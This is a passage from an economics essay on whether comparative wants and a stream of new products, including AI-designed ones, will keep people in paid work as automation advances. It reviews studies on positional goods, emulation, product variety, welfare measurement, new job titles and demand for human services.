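People who say that $10 million would be enough may be imagining that they alone have it. If everyone had it, many of them would want more, because some of what they want is to be better off than other people. Keynes expected these relative needs to be the ones that are never satisfied. The American economist Thorstein Veblen had described them in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), arguing that rich people spend conspicuously to show their wealth and that everyone else tries to copy the people just above them.

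In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called things "positional goods" if their value depends on other people not having them. Suppose a town has a hundred families and ten houses that overlook the sea. The ten richest families buy them for £400,000 each. If every family's income doubles, the same ten families will probably live in the same houses, which will cost about £800,000 each. The other ninety will be able to afford bigger kitchens but will still have no sea view.

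The extra money spent on the houses also creates no work, because it goes to the previous owners. Rivalry does create work when people compete by buying things that someone has to make. Suppose two sisters each work four extra hours a week to afford a better car than the other's. Both buy better cars, so neither gets ahead, but their spending pays car workers, and together they give up eight hours of free time a week.

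If rivalry like this is common, people should work longer where the rich are further ahead. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, found that greater inequality went with longer hours in ten countries between 1963 and 1998. They describe the effect as large, and it remained when they allowed for lasting differences between the countries, such as climate or religion. *Doing the best you can*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, plots a similar relationship over the whole twentieth century. People generally worked longer in years when the richest one per cent took more of the national income.

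But Carr objects that Bowles and Park could not allow for features of a country that change over time. Unions lost members and governments cut top tax rates in some countries during those years, and either change could have raised both inequality and hours. The same problem weakens the studies of advertising and working time.

Bowles and Park gave another reason for caution in a later paper with Seung-Yun Oh, *Veblen effects, political representation, and the reduction in working time*. They argue that emulation makes employees want longer hours, but that employers may set hours longer than even these employees want. Workers then try to shorten them through unions or the law. If so, long hours in an unequal country may partly result from workers having little power, rather than from their wish to keep up with the neighbours.

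Spending is better evidence, because people have more control over it. Bertrand and Morse (*Trickle-Down Consumption*, 2016) found that American households outside the top group spent a larger share of their income when the rich people around them earned and spent more. They concluded that expectations of higher future income, rising wealth and higher local prices could not fully explain this. The households also shifted their spending towards things other people can see. Bertrand and Morse estimated in an earlier version, reported in the Bangor Daily News (*Trickle-down consumption*, 2013), that middle-income households would have saved between 2.6 and 3.2 per cent more without this effect.

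The economist Robert Frank calls this pattern an expenditure cascade. The richest families buy bigger houses, the families just below them feel that theirs are small and spend more, and so on down to people whose incomes haven't risen at all. Building the bigger houses takes workers, so a cascade supports employment as long as the families lower down can pay for it by saving less. The paper *Trickledown Consumption* links higher top incomes to more reports of financial distress and more personal bankruptcies.

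### Wanting what others can't have

Families may copy their rich neighbours because they envy them or because the neighbours have found a better kitchen. An experiment can separate these motives. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that people enjoy owning a good more when someone who can't get it wants it even more than they do. In their simplest formula, a good is worth v + α × (w − v) to its owner, where v is how much she likes it for itself, w is how much the keenest person left out would like it, and α is the strength of the motive. The second term counts only if w is larger than v.

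Suppose Maya would pay £5 for a print because she likes the picture, and α is a half. If someone who would have paid £9 can't buy one, the print is worth £7 to her. If the person left out would have paid only £3, or if everybody who wants a print can buy one, it is worth £5 to her. The extra £2 exists only while someone who would pay more than Maya can't buy a print, so growth cannot provide it for everyone.

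In one experiment, 118 people wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt made specially for the study. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by lying. In some sessions he first rolled a die to exclude some people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some people could not. In another study, 100 people made offers for an art print, and the median offer rose from $4 to $6 when 40 per cent of the group would be excluded.

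Imas has since written that people's willingness to pay roughly doubled when others were excluded. The median for the T-shirt did roughly double, but the rise for the print was 50 per cent. Imas and Madarász describe the effect on the T-shirt as nearly 50 per cent, presumably because the average rose less than the median.

The reason for the effect matters more than its size. People might have assumed that a rationed T-shirt was better, or felt lucky to be chosen. So in a further online study, 446 people made offers for a print, knowing that one, two or three others might be prevented from getting one. Among those who knew that these others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer rose from $3.67 with one person at risk of missing out to $4.35 with three. Those who knew that the others wanted it less offered about the same each time. Among the people who knew that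 others wanted the print more, 51 per cent offered more as the number at risk rose, 29 per cent didn't change their offer and 20 per cent offered less.

This is good evidence that many people like having what others want but don't have. Imas argues that because such wants are comparative, they are hard to fill, so people will spend a growing share of their money on them as they get richer. That may well be right, but the experiments didn't test it. They varied who could buy the goods, which cost a few dollars, but not anyone's income. Someone might pay double for an exclusive T-shirt and still not want to spend a larger share of her income on exclusive things when her salary rises.

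Excluding customers can also raise spending without creating work. In the study with 100 people, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to make would have earned more by turning away 40 per cent of the customers, because the rest would have paid much more. A firm that does this may sell fewer prints and need fewer people to make them, and the extra money goes to its owners.

### What sellers add

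People want to outdo each other even when no seller encourages them to, so this want is demand-driven. Imas and Madarász give the example of two sisters in a house full of toys, each of whom wants only the toy the other is playing with.

Sellers have considerable influence over which things people compete for and how fiercely. The streetwear company Supreme sells fairly ordinary clothes in small batches that often sell out within minutes. Popular restaurants let queues form instead of raising prices or adding tables. Some luxury brands destroy unsold stock to keep their goods exclusive. Imas and Madarász interpret these practices as ways to make customers want the goods more, and in their experiments, turning some people away was enough to have that effect.

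A firm that rations its jackets has to leave some demand unserved, since the jackets appeal partly because other people can't get them. Unlike the persuasion Galbraith had in mind, rationing creates or strengthens a want that the firm can't satisfy for everyone. Rothbard asked why a firm would create a want when it could serve an existing one. Here the firm does both, because the new want for a particular jacket draws on the existing want to stand out.

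Galbraith's other route was emulation, and Bertrand and Morse suggest a similar one. Besides status, they think "supply-driven demand" may explain why middle-income households near the rich spend more. When rich people have more money, shops and restaurants open to serve them, and people with less money see what is on sale and start to want it. A restaurant opened for the rich thus creates a want in other people by producing the meal. The evidence on visible goods fits this explanation as well as it fits competition for status, and the two are hard to separate, since a family that books a table may want the food, the company it will be seen in, or both.

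Sellers can also give people more things to compete over. If only ten houses have a sea view, the families who miss out can still collect rare trainers, enter their dogs in shows or run faster marathons. Each new contest has its own winners and can create work, such as making the trainers. The number of comparative wants can therefore grow, and none of them ever fills up.

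## How new products create wants, and how fast they arrive

Rivalry sustains some wants however rich people get, but firms can also invent things that nobody could have wanted before. Some inventions differ so much from earlier goods that no quantity of them could replace the invention.

### A society that has only horses

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, named the Golden Horde after the medieval Mongol state, where people can buy only horses. However many horses a person owns, his satisfaction stays below a limit, the "utility ceiling". Trammell thinks that middle-class people today live above that ceiling, so no number of horses could compensate them for losing everything invented since.

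In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) imagines giving everyone a million horses. A single owner of that many horses would be a great lord and might enjoy that more than a smartphone, but if everyone has them, nobody outranks anybody else. Trammell then relies on the intuition that the horses wouldn't make up for the lack of modern goods, which most people will probably share if they picture having an abscessed tooth without modern dentistry. He guesses that today's goods can also satisfy people only up to a limit, and that new goods have raised this limit many times before.

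Many new products, such as a loaf twice the size of the old one, give people nothing they couldn't have had by buying more of an existing product. Antibiotics, by contrast, gave people something that no amount of money could buy before. The banker Nathan Rothschild had an enormous fortune and still died of an infection in 1836, as Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads*.

### How fast the ceiling has to rise

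In his essay for Forethought, Trammell also lets the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods, which he had fixed at 10, rise as people invent new goods. A person who spends x thousand pounds a year then gets satisfaction u = N(1 − e^(−x/N)), where N is the ceiling. The marginal utility of money is e^(−x/N), so it depends only on the ratio of spending to the ceiling.

| Spending (x) | Ceiling (N) | Satisfaction | Marginal utility |
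|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.6 | 0.37 |

If a woman's spending doubles from £10,000 to £20,000 while the range of goods stays the same, she gets much less from her last pound than she did before. If new goods then raise the ceiling, N, to 20, her last pound is worth 0.37 again, as it was when she spent £10,000. So N has to grow as fast as people's spending for an extra pound to stay worth as much to them.

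Once the ceiling is 20, spending £13,900 a year gives her 10 points of satisfaction, which no amount of spending could quite have given her before. New goods matter much less to people who still lack the old ones. Doubling the ceiling raises satisfaction by only 5 per cent for someone spending £2,000 a year, compared with 46 per cent for someone spending £20,000.

People can stay interested in paid work even if N grows more slowly than spending, because they mostly get richer through higher hourly pay. They decide whether to work an extra hour by what its pay would buy. If hourly pay doubles and the last pound is worth half as much to them, an extra hour is worth the same as before. The table shows how high the ceiling has to be if hourly pay doubles each time spending does.

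| Spending | Ceiling that keeps the last pound as valuable | Ceiling that keeps the last hour's pay as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 16.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 26.0 |

In the first doubling, the ceiling has to rise by 18 per cent to keep an hour's work as attractive as before. In the third, it has to rise by 55 per cent, and the required rise approaches 100 per cent in later doublings. On this formula, new wants can lag well behind income for a few generations, but not for ever.

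### Growth from a stream of new goods

In a growth model that Masanao Aoki and Hiroshi Yoshikawa proposed in 2002, demand for each good grows quickly at first and then levels off, so an economy keeps growing only if new goods keep coming. In a 2008 model by Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller, every good starts as a luxury and ends as a necessity, as the fridge did. The economy can still grow at a steady rate because new luxuries keep appearing.

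In Greenwood and Uysal's model, a firm pays a fixed labour cost for each new good. As productivity and incomes rise, more goods can cover that cost. Greenwood and Uysal used the model to reproduce the decline of American farming, which employed 74 per cent of workers in 1800 and less than 2.5 per cent in 2000.

Fixed costs help explain why new goods tend to arrive when people have money to spare. Suppose a firm must spend £5 million to develop a folding bicycle and would make £50 on each one. It needs 100,000 buyers to break even, but only 60,000 people can afford one. If automation then makes food cheaper, and this leaves another 40,000 people with enough money, the firm can go ahead.

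Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, complained that most economic theory left out such cases by assuming that the set of goods never changes. He attributed this partly to the difficult mathematics of fixed costs, and suspected that people also dislike admitting that the world could easily have contained different things.

There is evidence that firms introduce more products where spending is growing. According to *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017), firms launched more products for richer American households as those households spent more, and the extra competition held down the prices of existing products. Annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. The study used changes in the country's age and income distributions to separate the effect of demand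 from the effect of firms having better ideas. This gives some support to the view that new wants will keep up with automation, since the money people save on old goods attracts new ones, but the new goods go mainly to richer households.

### How many new goods are enough?

Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that measured growth can stay steady with the same number of new goods each year, provided that goods get cheaper as they age and very old ones take up little of people's spending. Under these conditions, the number of goods doesn't have to grow by a constant percentage, which would require inventors to produce more new ones every year.

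In a simple example, one new good appears each year. A year's supply costs £1,000 at first and 5 per cent less each year after that, and a family buys a year's supply of every good there is. Its spending eventually levels off at £20,000 a year. From then on, its existing goods cost £1,000 less each year, which pays for the new one. Last year's goods now cost £19,000, so the family's consumption, measured at each year's prices, grows by 5.3 per cent every year, even though it gains only one good a year.

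If machines make the old goods 10 per cent cheaper each year instead of 5, the family saves £2,000 a year, and one new good uses up only half of it. Firms then have to launch two new goods a year to absorb the money. New wants keep pace with automation if new goods take up as much spending each year as cheaper old goods free up.

Trammell's formula doesn't let old goods become almost free while new ones stay expensive, so its requirement that N grow in proportion to spending may seem more demanding than this one. The family in the example spends £20,000 every year and the newest good always costs £1,000, so its income never grows when measured in the newest goods.

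### Counting new products

Shops sell far more kinds of things than they used to. Greenwood and Uysal report that Americans could choose from 140 vehicle models in the early 1970s and 260 by the late 1990s. The number of packaged foods on sale rose from 2,000 in 1980 to about 10,800 by around the same time. In 2001 Mark Bils and Peter Klenow studied variety less directly, by looking at how households moved their spending away from categories in which the range of goods hardly changed. They concluded that variety had begun to grow faster.

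Counting new products gives a new flavour of crisps the same weight as a new vaccine, so it helps to know what people buy. *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand* (Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi, 2019) used records from about 60,000 American households a year that scanned their shopping. Shops sold about 70,000 varieties in a typical year, and a household bought about 350 of them. A third of its spending went on varieties it had not bought the year before, but only about 1.3 per cent went on varieties new to the American market.

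About half of the changes in total spending on these goods came from households adding or dropping products, and the other half from people buying more or less of their usual products. When the government sent households a one-off payment in 2008, over a third of the extra spending came from changes in which products they bought. About a third of the increase in spending on added products went to varieties that the household hadn't bought in earlier years and bought again within a year.

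So people with more money do try products that are new to them, and most of those products have been on sale for some time. Households would still have plenty to try even if invention slowed. But many of these products hardly meet a new want. Michelacci and colleagues count Häagen-Dazs frozen yogurt and Häagen-Dazs ice cream as separate varieties, and someone who switches from one to the other still wants a cold dessert. Their records also cover only about 13 per cent of household spending, mostly groceries and household supplies. They leave out most of the products that might raise the limit on what people want, such as new medical treatments.

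### What new products are worth

Another approach is to estimate how much better off new products make people. Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *New Products*, began with share prices. On the day a company announced a new product, its shares rose on average by about 0.29 per cent more than the wider market's movement implied. For a company worth $100 billion, that means investors expect the product to bring in about $290 million of profit over its lifetime. The researchers then used a model of competition to estimate what rivals lose and customers gain.

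Estimates of the annual gain from new products vary widely between versions of *New Products*. A preliminary draft put the gain at 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of American GDP. The October 2025 version put it at 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, with about 60 per cent going to producers, and another version put it at 0.9 to 2.2 per cent, with 39 per cent going to producers. All of these estimates cover only companies listed on the stock market and count upgrades as new products. In the preliminary draft, the most valuable tenth of products accounted for more than 85 per cent of the gains, so a simple count of launches would be a poor guide to their value.

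The estimates are so uncertain partly because customers' gains depend on what they would have paid if the price had been much higher, which nobody has observed. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2019) calculated the benefit of new frozen juices from the same sales records using two standard assumptions about demand, and one gave a gain five times as large as the other. Estimates of the gains from the telephone are unlikely to be more precise.

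The choice of method matters even more over longer periods. Greenwood and Uysal estimated that welfare in the United States grew by at least 1.5 per cent a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10 per cent. At the lower rate, people became about 20 times better off over the two centuries, and at the higher rate more than 100 million times better off. One method measures how much income a modern person could lose before being no better off than someone in 1800. Another measures how much money a person in 1800 would have needed to live as well as people do now, which is a far larger sum because most modern goods weren't for sale. Horii points out that this sum is infinite if people would refuse to live 200 years ago however much money they had.

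Improvements to old goods also make it hard to measure how much consumption has grown. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports on two MIT scholars who used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues. In 1922, $5.98 bought a plain gingham dress, and in 1928 an ornate all-silk one. After adjusting for such improvements, the scholars found that Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, rather than 10.3-fold.

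The catalogues can't show whether these improvements satisfied existing wants or created new ones. If a better dress just provides more of what a plain one does, Americans had nearly four times as much as the official figures imply and should have been much closer to having enough. If a better dress satisfies wants that no number of gingham dresses could, the improvements left people with more to want.

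How much good a product does is also a poor guide to how much people will want to buy afterwards. A pill that cured hay fever in one dose would be worth a great deal to sufferers, but they would buy it only once. Players of a card game with new packs every month may spend hundreds of pounds a year on it and be little happier as a result. The welfare estimates would favour the pill, though the card game does more to keep people spending.

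GDP growth is no better as a measure. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that makes only food, and whose output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 per cent a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well. But as they fill up on food, they shift their spending to quartets, and measured growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. New goods often start out expensive and slow to make, so an economy that invents more of them could appear to grow more slowly.

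### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates are a better guide to whether money is losing its value to people. Suppose a saver cares 1 per cent less about next year than about this year and is content with a 3 per cent interest rate. She must expect a pound next year to bring her about 2 per cent less satisfaction than a pound today, or she would save more. Trammell uses this to estimate how fast the range of products grows. In his model the interest rate is r = δ + η(g_C − g_N), where δ is people's impatience, g_C is the growth rate of consumption, g_N is the growth rate of the range of products, and η measures how quickly the extra satisfaction from each product falls as people consume more of it. If r is 3 per cent, δ is 1 per cent, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, then the product range grows by 1 per cent a year.

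Trammell and Jones applied similar reasoning to American history. They assumed that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, and took the interest rate to be the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point. After inflation, that averaged 1.9 per cent from 1980 to 2024. On these assumptions, the marginal utility of a dollar fell by 0.9 per cent a year, or about a third over the period.

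For comparison, consumption growing at 2 per cent a year would have risen 2.4-fold over the same period. So new wants didn't keep up with income well enough to keep the last dollar as valuable as before. But if a worker's hourly pay rose as fast as consumption, an hour's pay was worth about 60 per cent more to her in 2024 than in 1980, even though each dollar was worth less.

This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of whether new wants arrive faster than automation satisfies old ones, but the result depends heavily on the interest rate and the period chosen. If the right interest rate is two percentage points higher than the one used, the dollar lost almost three quarters of its value, and an hour's pay was worth less in 2024 than in 1980. From 1940 to 2024, the marginal utility of a dollar rose by 0.1 per cent a year, but only because of the 1940s, when inflation cost savers 3.9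 per cent a year. Without that decade, it fell by about 0.6 per cent a year.

Trammell and Jones used the figure to measure how much better people's lives have become. They combined it with the extra pay people want for taking risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they value a life at $10 million. Trammell and Jones multiplied this value by the marginal utility of a dollar to get the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives. They found that it may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual methods suggest that it roughly doubled. They think a natural explanation is that new and better goods have raised the ceiling. However, if the interest rate is four percentage points above that on government debt, their method implies that expected satisfaction has fallen by more than half.

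Even a perfect measure of the interest rate would not prove that new products were the reason people kept valuing extra money. Trammell notes that people would also go on valuing it if they got used to a higher standard of living, or wanted to keep up with neighbours who were getting richer too. Either would affect interest rates in the same way as a stream of inventions.

### Whether a new product creates a want or reveals one

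Rothschild badly wanted to recover from his infection, so an antibiotic would have served a want he already had, a demand-driven want by the definitions used here. Nobody in the Golden Horde wanted a video game. Both products would raise the ceiling, so we can't tell from a higher ceiling whether a want existed before the product did.

Trammell's model also assumes that a new product can never make anyone worse off, since people can always ignore it. In practice they sometimes can't. Once most families in a town own cars, the shops may move to the ring road, and a woman who was happy without a car now needs one to buy groceries. Molinari and Turino's model of advertising can describe her position. In that model, people get satisfaction only from what they consume above some level of need, and hers has risen.

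| | Satisfaction | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new product | 8.6 | 0.14 |
| The product lifts the ceiling to 20 | 12.6 | 0.37 |
| The product raises her needs by £10,000 | 6.3 | 0.37 |

She is equally keen to earn another pound in the last two rows, so an economist who watched her work and shop couldn't tell the two cases apart. But the product has made her much better off in one and much worse off in the other.

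The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors used social media to distinguish the two. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. On average, the students wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when asked about a plan in which the other students at their university would also give it up, the average student would have paid to make it happen, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Many of them used the products mainly because being the only one without them was worse, and would have preferred that the products didn't exist.

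Their result weakens a common way of valuing free products. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, estimated the value of Facebook and smartphone cameras from experiments in which people chose whether to give them up. If each person decides alone, the estimate counts not being left out as a benefit of the product. The error is probably small for cameras, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't have one, but it could be large for any product that people use because others do.

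The experiment is good evidence that a product can create a want in its users and leave many of them worse off, even though each would refuse to give it up alone. Galbraith's doctor, who knocks people down and then treats them, fits this case better than he fits most advertising. But the students are a narrow group, and two social media platforms are a small part of what people buy.

### When AI designs the products

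Trammell expects machines to invent goods as well as make them. He thinks advanced AI could invent a nearly unlimited range of things, so new wants could keep arising for a very long time. But AI would also make existing goods cheaper, so it would speed up both the creation of new wants and the satisfaction of old ones.

Inventing may get harder as the easy ideas run out. If doubling the research less than doubles N, an economy with more and more machines would do best to put a growing share of them into research, because more of the same goods can't make up for a lack of new ones. Trammell thinks research could eventually take up almost all of the economy's resources. New wants could then keep up, but only with an enormous number of machines devoted to research.

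How much AI speeds up invention depends on the product. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Suppose a medicine takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. If AI cuts the design time to almost nothing, the medicine still takes six years, so new medicines arrive only about 1.7 times as fast. A video game is nearly all design, so it could appear in days. On this reasoning, AI would speed up new games, clothes and software much more than the treatments that Rothschild would have paid for. Jones's paper offers a framework for measuring these effects but doesn't establish how much faster consumer products are arriving.

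By late 2026 there was better evidence about AI as a new product. *What is Generative AI Worth?* surveyed American adults on how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. That puts the value to users at $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026.

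But the median answer in March was only $11.40. Half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for that amount or less, while a minority valued them very highly. Some of the value may come from the fear of falling behind classmates or colleagues who use them. The researchers asked people about giving up chatbots individually, and Bursztyn's students gave very different answers when they imagined everyone giving up the product.

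These figures measure what chatbots are worth to people, which can be far more than people pay for them. A free product can therefore lift the ceiling without using up any of the money people save as old goods get cheaper. If the new good in the earlier example cost nothing, the family would enjoy it and still have £1,000 left over. AI may well design many free products, since copying software costs almost nothing.

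Time also limits how fast wants can grow. A woman with three free hours an evening can't play a thousand new games a day, however good they are. The number of products on sale would rise enormously, but each game she took up would replace another, so her wants would grow only to the extent that the new games were better than the old ones.

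## Whether new wants need human workers

New wants give people work only if satisfying them takes human labour. In the past it nearly always did, because no machine could do the whole job. But if an AI system designs a new game, and machines host and sell it, players may love it without anyone earning a wage from it.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify the occupations people write on census forms, and adds a title when enough people start reporting it. It added fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared editions of the index going back to 1930 and concluded that most American workers are now in specialities that appeared after 1940. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) report the estimate as roughly 60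 per cent of employment in 2018, and 74 per cent among professionals.

Public census files show how many people work in a broad occupation, but not which title each of them holds, so researchers used the share of titles that were new to estimate the share of workers doing new work. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. This assumes that a new title has as many workers as an old one from the start.

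In a follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) obtained the job descriptions that people wrote on survey forms between 2011 and 2023. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers had jobs introduced since 1970, compared with the shortcut's estimate of about one in three. The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though perhaps by less, because job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers.

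A new job title also doesn't always mean a new want. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but careers like theirs are rare. More often, a new title marks a speciality within an old trade, such as wiring solar panels, or a small trade that has grown, such as nail care.

Some of these jobs come from new technology and others from changes in what people want and can afford. Autor and his co-authors used a language model to sort the titles and linked slightly more than half of the new ones to technology. But only about a third of the people doing new work in 2011–2023 held those titles. The rest had jobs such as conference planner and mental health aide. So changing tastes and rising incomes seem to have created a good deal of work without new technology.

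Workers in new jobs also earned about 1.8 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The advantage was 4.7 per cent for job titles introduced after 2000 and had vanished for titles from the 1970s, which suggests that the extra pay reflects scarce skills that other people gradually learn.

### When new tasks replace automated ones

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this history with a model in which people do some production tasks and machines do the others. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines bring labour back into production, the reinstatement effect.

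Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each receiving an equal share of all spending, and people do 60 of them. The labour share is 60 per cent. Machines then take over ten of those tasks, and the labour share falls to 50 per cent. Now new products add 25 tasks. If people do all of these, they do 75 of 125 tasks, and the labour share returns to 60 per cent. If machines do all of them, people do 50 of 125, and it falls to 40 per cent. New products can therefore raise or lower the labour share, depending on whether people or machines make them, though total pay may rise either way if output grows enough.

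To find out where new tasks come from, *New Frontiers* compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. It counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if the patent resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if the patent resembled the tasks its workers do. A 1999 method for repairing fingernails augmented the work of beauticians. A 1976 machine for processing post automated the work of mail handlers. A 1979 wash-and-wear coat automated the work of dry cleaners, showing that a new product can remove work by letting customers do without a service.

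New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmenting patents, but automating patents did not lead to new titles. Employment and pay grew in the occupations that inventions augmented and shrank in the ones they automated. The researchers got similar results when they used only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, so the inventions probably caused the changes. They also found that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it more than before, though they think their measures are too rough to be sure.

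Demand also affected where new work appeared. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new job titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the population's age led to new titles in occupations where they raised demand. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that the government's expansion of research and manufacturing in the Second World War accounted for a huge amount of new work in the 1940s.

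Workers whose tasks are automated often don't get the new tasks. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade. In a June 2026 interview that Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas said the operators found other work but at lower pay. The kind of new work available has also changed. Before 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions, with some in low-paid services.

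New jobs may also take years to show up in the statistics. Esposito and Zhang point out that job titles from the 1980s accounted for 3.8 per cent of American labour in 1990, while titles from the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent in 2000, more than twenty years after the first popular personal computers. However, Autor and his co-authors say that the Census Bureau hardly updated its index of job titles in 1990, for administrative reasons, which weakens this evidence of a delay. Records of firms are more reliable. Between 1982 and 1998, new employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million.

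Esposito and Zhang found no link up to early 2026 between an industry's exposure to language models and the number of jobs its firms created or cut. They note that their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI slowly, but that they would see the same result if AI had no effect.

All these records come from a time when machines couldn't do most new tasks. They show that people got the work when only people could do it, but not who would get it if machines could do it equally well.

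### Imas's case for human services

In April 2026 Imas argued that people would still get much of the work of meeting new wants, because customers would want humans to do it. A human-intrinsic good is one that buyers value partly because a human provides it. Imas calls the part of the economy that sells such goods the "relational sector", and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and craft work as well as the arts.

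His first example is Starbucks. Coffee machines have existed for years, and the company tried to run its shops with more of them and fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, among other things, had persuaded customers to stay longer.

Imas expects AI to make most goods cheaper at once, as machines did with food and cloth, and people to spend the savings on things they value for their human element. Suppose a family spends £20,000 a year on machine-made goods and £10,000 on human services. The goods then fall to a tenth of their price, and the family buys three times as many for £6,000. With the same income, it has £24,000 left for human services. Even if these double in price, the family can buy 20 per cent more of them than before.

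Economists usually treat the rising relative price of services as a problem, known as Baumol's cost disease. When factories become ten times as productive, a nurse still can't look after ten times as many patients, but her pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Imas regards the rising price of services as good news for workers, since a growing share of spending goes to work that machines don't do.

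Some of his evidence is that rich households spend disproportionately on eating out, entertainment and education. He adds that the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Comin and Mestieri offer some support from the recent past. In their model, rising incomes shift spending towards services that employ many high- and low-skilled workers. This shift explains 64 per cent of the rise in low-skilled occupations' share of American employment between 1980 and 2016, and 28 per cent of the rise for high-skilled ones. But they were explaining which jobs people do, which is separate from how much of national income goes to pay.

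Imas claims only that the human sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, and accepts that the labour share may well shrink. He also limits the argument to rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on making commodities for export.

The spending figures don't show that people are paying to have a human serve them. A restaurant bill also covers ingredients and rent, and a rich family may choose a restaurant for its cooking. Many of the 50 million also spend their days on tasks such as washing up or filling in forms, and no customer cares whether a human does those. Imas therefore ran an experiment to test whether buyers value human involvement itself.

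### Prints by people and prints by AI

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for art prints. They told some bidders that a human had made the print and others that AI had been involved. They also told some that the print was the only copy and others that there were many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of a print made with AI by 21 per cent.

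Imas concludes that AI makes an object feel like something anyone could reproduce, even if the seller promises few copies. When he described the research to Patel two months later, he said that scarcity made no difference to the AI-made print. In both accounts, human work gained more from being scarce, but they differ on whether the AI work gained anything.

The experiment, like Imas's earlier ones with rationed goods, measured what people will pay for scarcity, which can raise an artist's income without creating work. Many people would stay in work only if buyers paid a premium for human effort in things that take a lot of it, such as cooking or nursing. Imas thinks they will, but he tested only prints.

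Other experiments on creative work have had mixed results. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued art less when it was labelled as made by AI or with its help. They valued an unlabelled piece more highly only when they were comparing it with AI art. So AI may lead buyers to value human work that they used to take for granted.

But people may praise human work without paying extra for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran an experiment with 654 people who had money at stake. In a summary for the research institute IZA, they write that many people who believe in the value of human labour "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are". They expect that some customers may eventually pay for human authorship while others care only about the story.

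### Trammell's reply

Trammell had already argued in his March 2026 essay for Forethought that human services probably won't take over the economy, mainly because people will keep inventing other things to buy. He accepts that human-intrinsic goods exist and that they could in theory take over, since machines can multiply without limit and people can't.

He compares human labour to Coca-Cola. Only one company makes it, many people love it, and the company can hold back supply to keep the price up. If the only other soft drink were 7Up, people would tire of 7Up as it became plentiful, and Coca-Cola's share of spending would rise. But other firms invented hundreds of drinks, and Coca-Cola Original's share of the American soda market fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, though it tastes as good as ever to the people who like it.

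Trammell tells a similar story about Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that people would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and then spend all their money on singers, since singing a song still takes as much labour as it always has. A thousand years later, spending on singers is still close to zero, largely because people now have cars and phones to buy.

He next argues that enjoying a human performance takes time and attention that a person can't spend on anything else. Suppose an evening with a live band gives a woman 10 points of satisfaction, and an evening with the best machine-made entertainment gives her 8. She goes to the concert if the ticket is cheap enough. If the machine-made evening improves to 12 points, she stays home even if the ticket is free. The same applies to appetite, since a meal cooked by a human takes the place of one she might like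 better.

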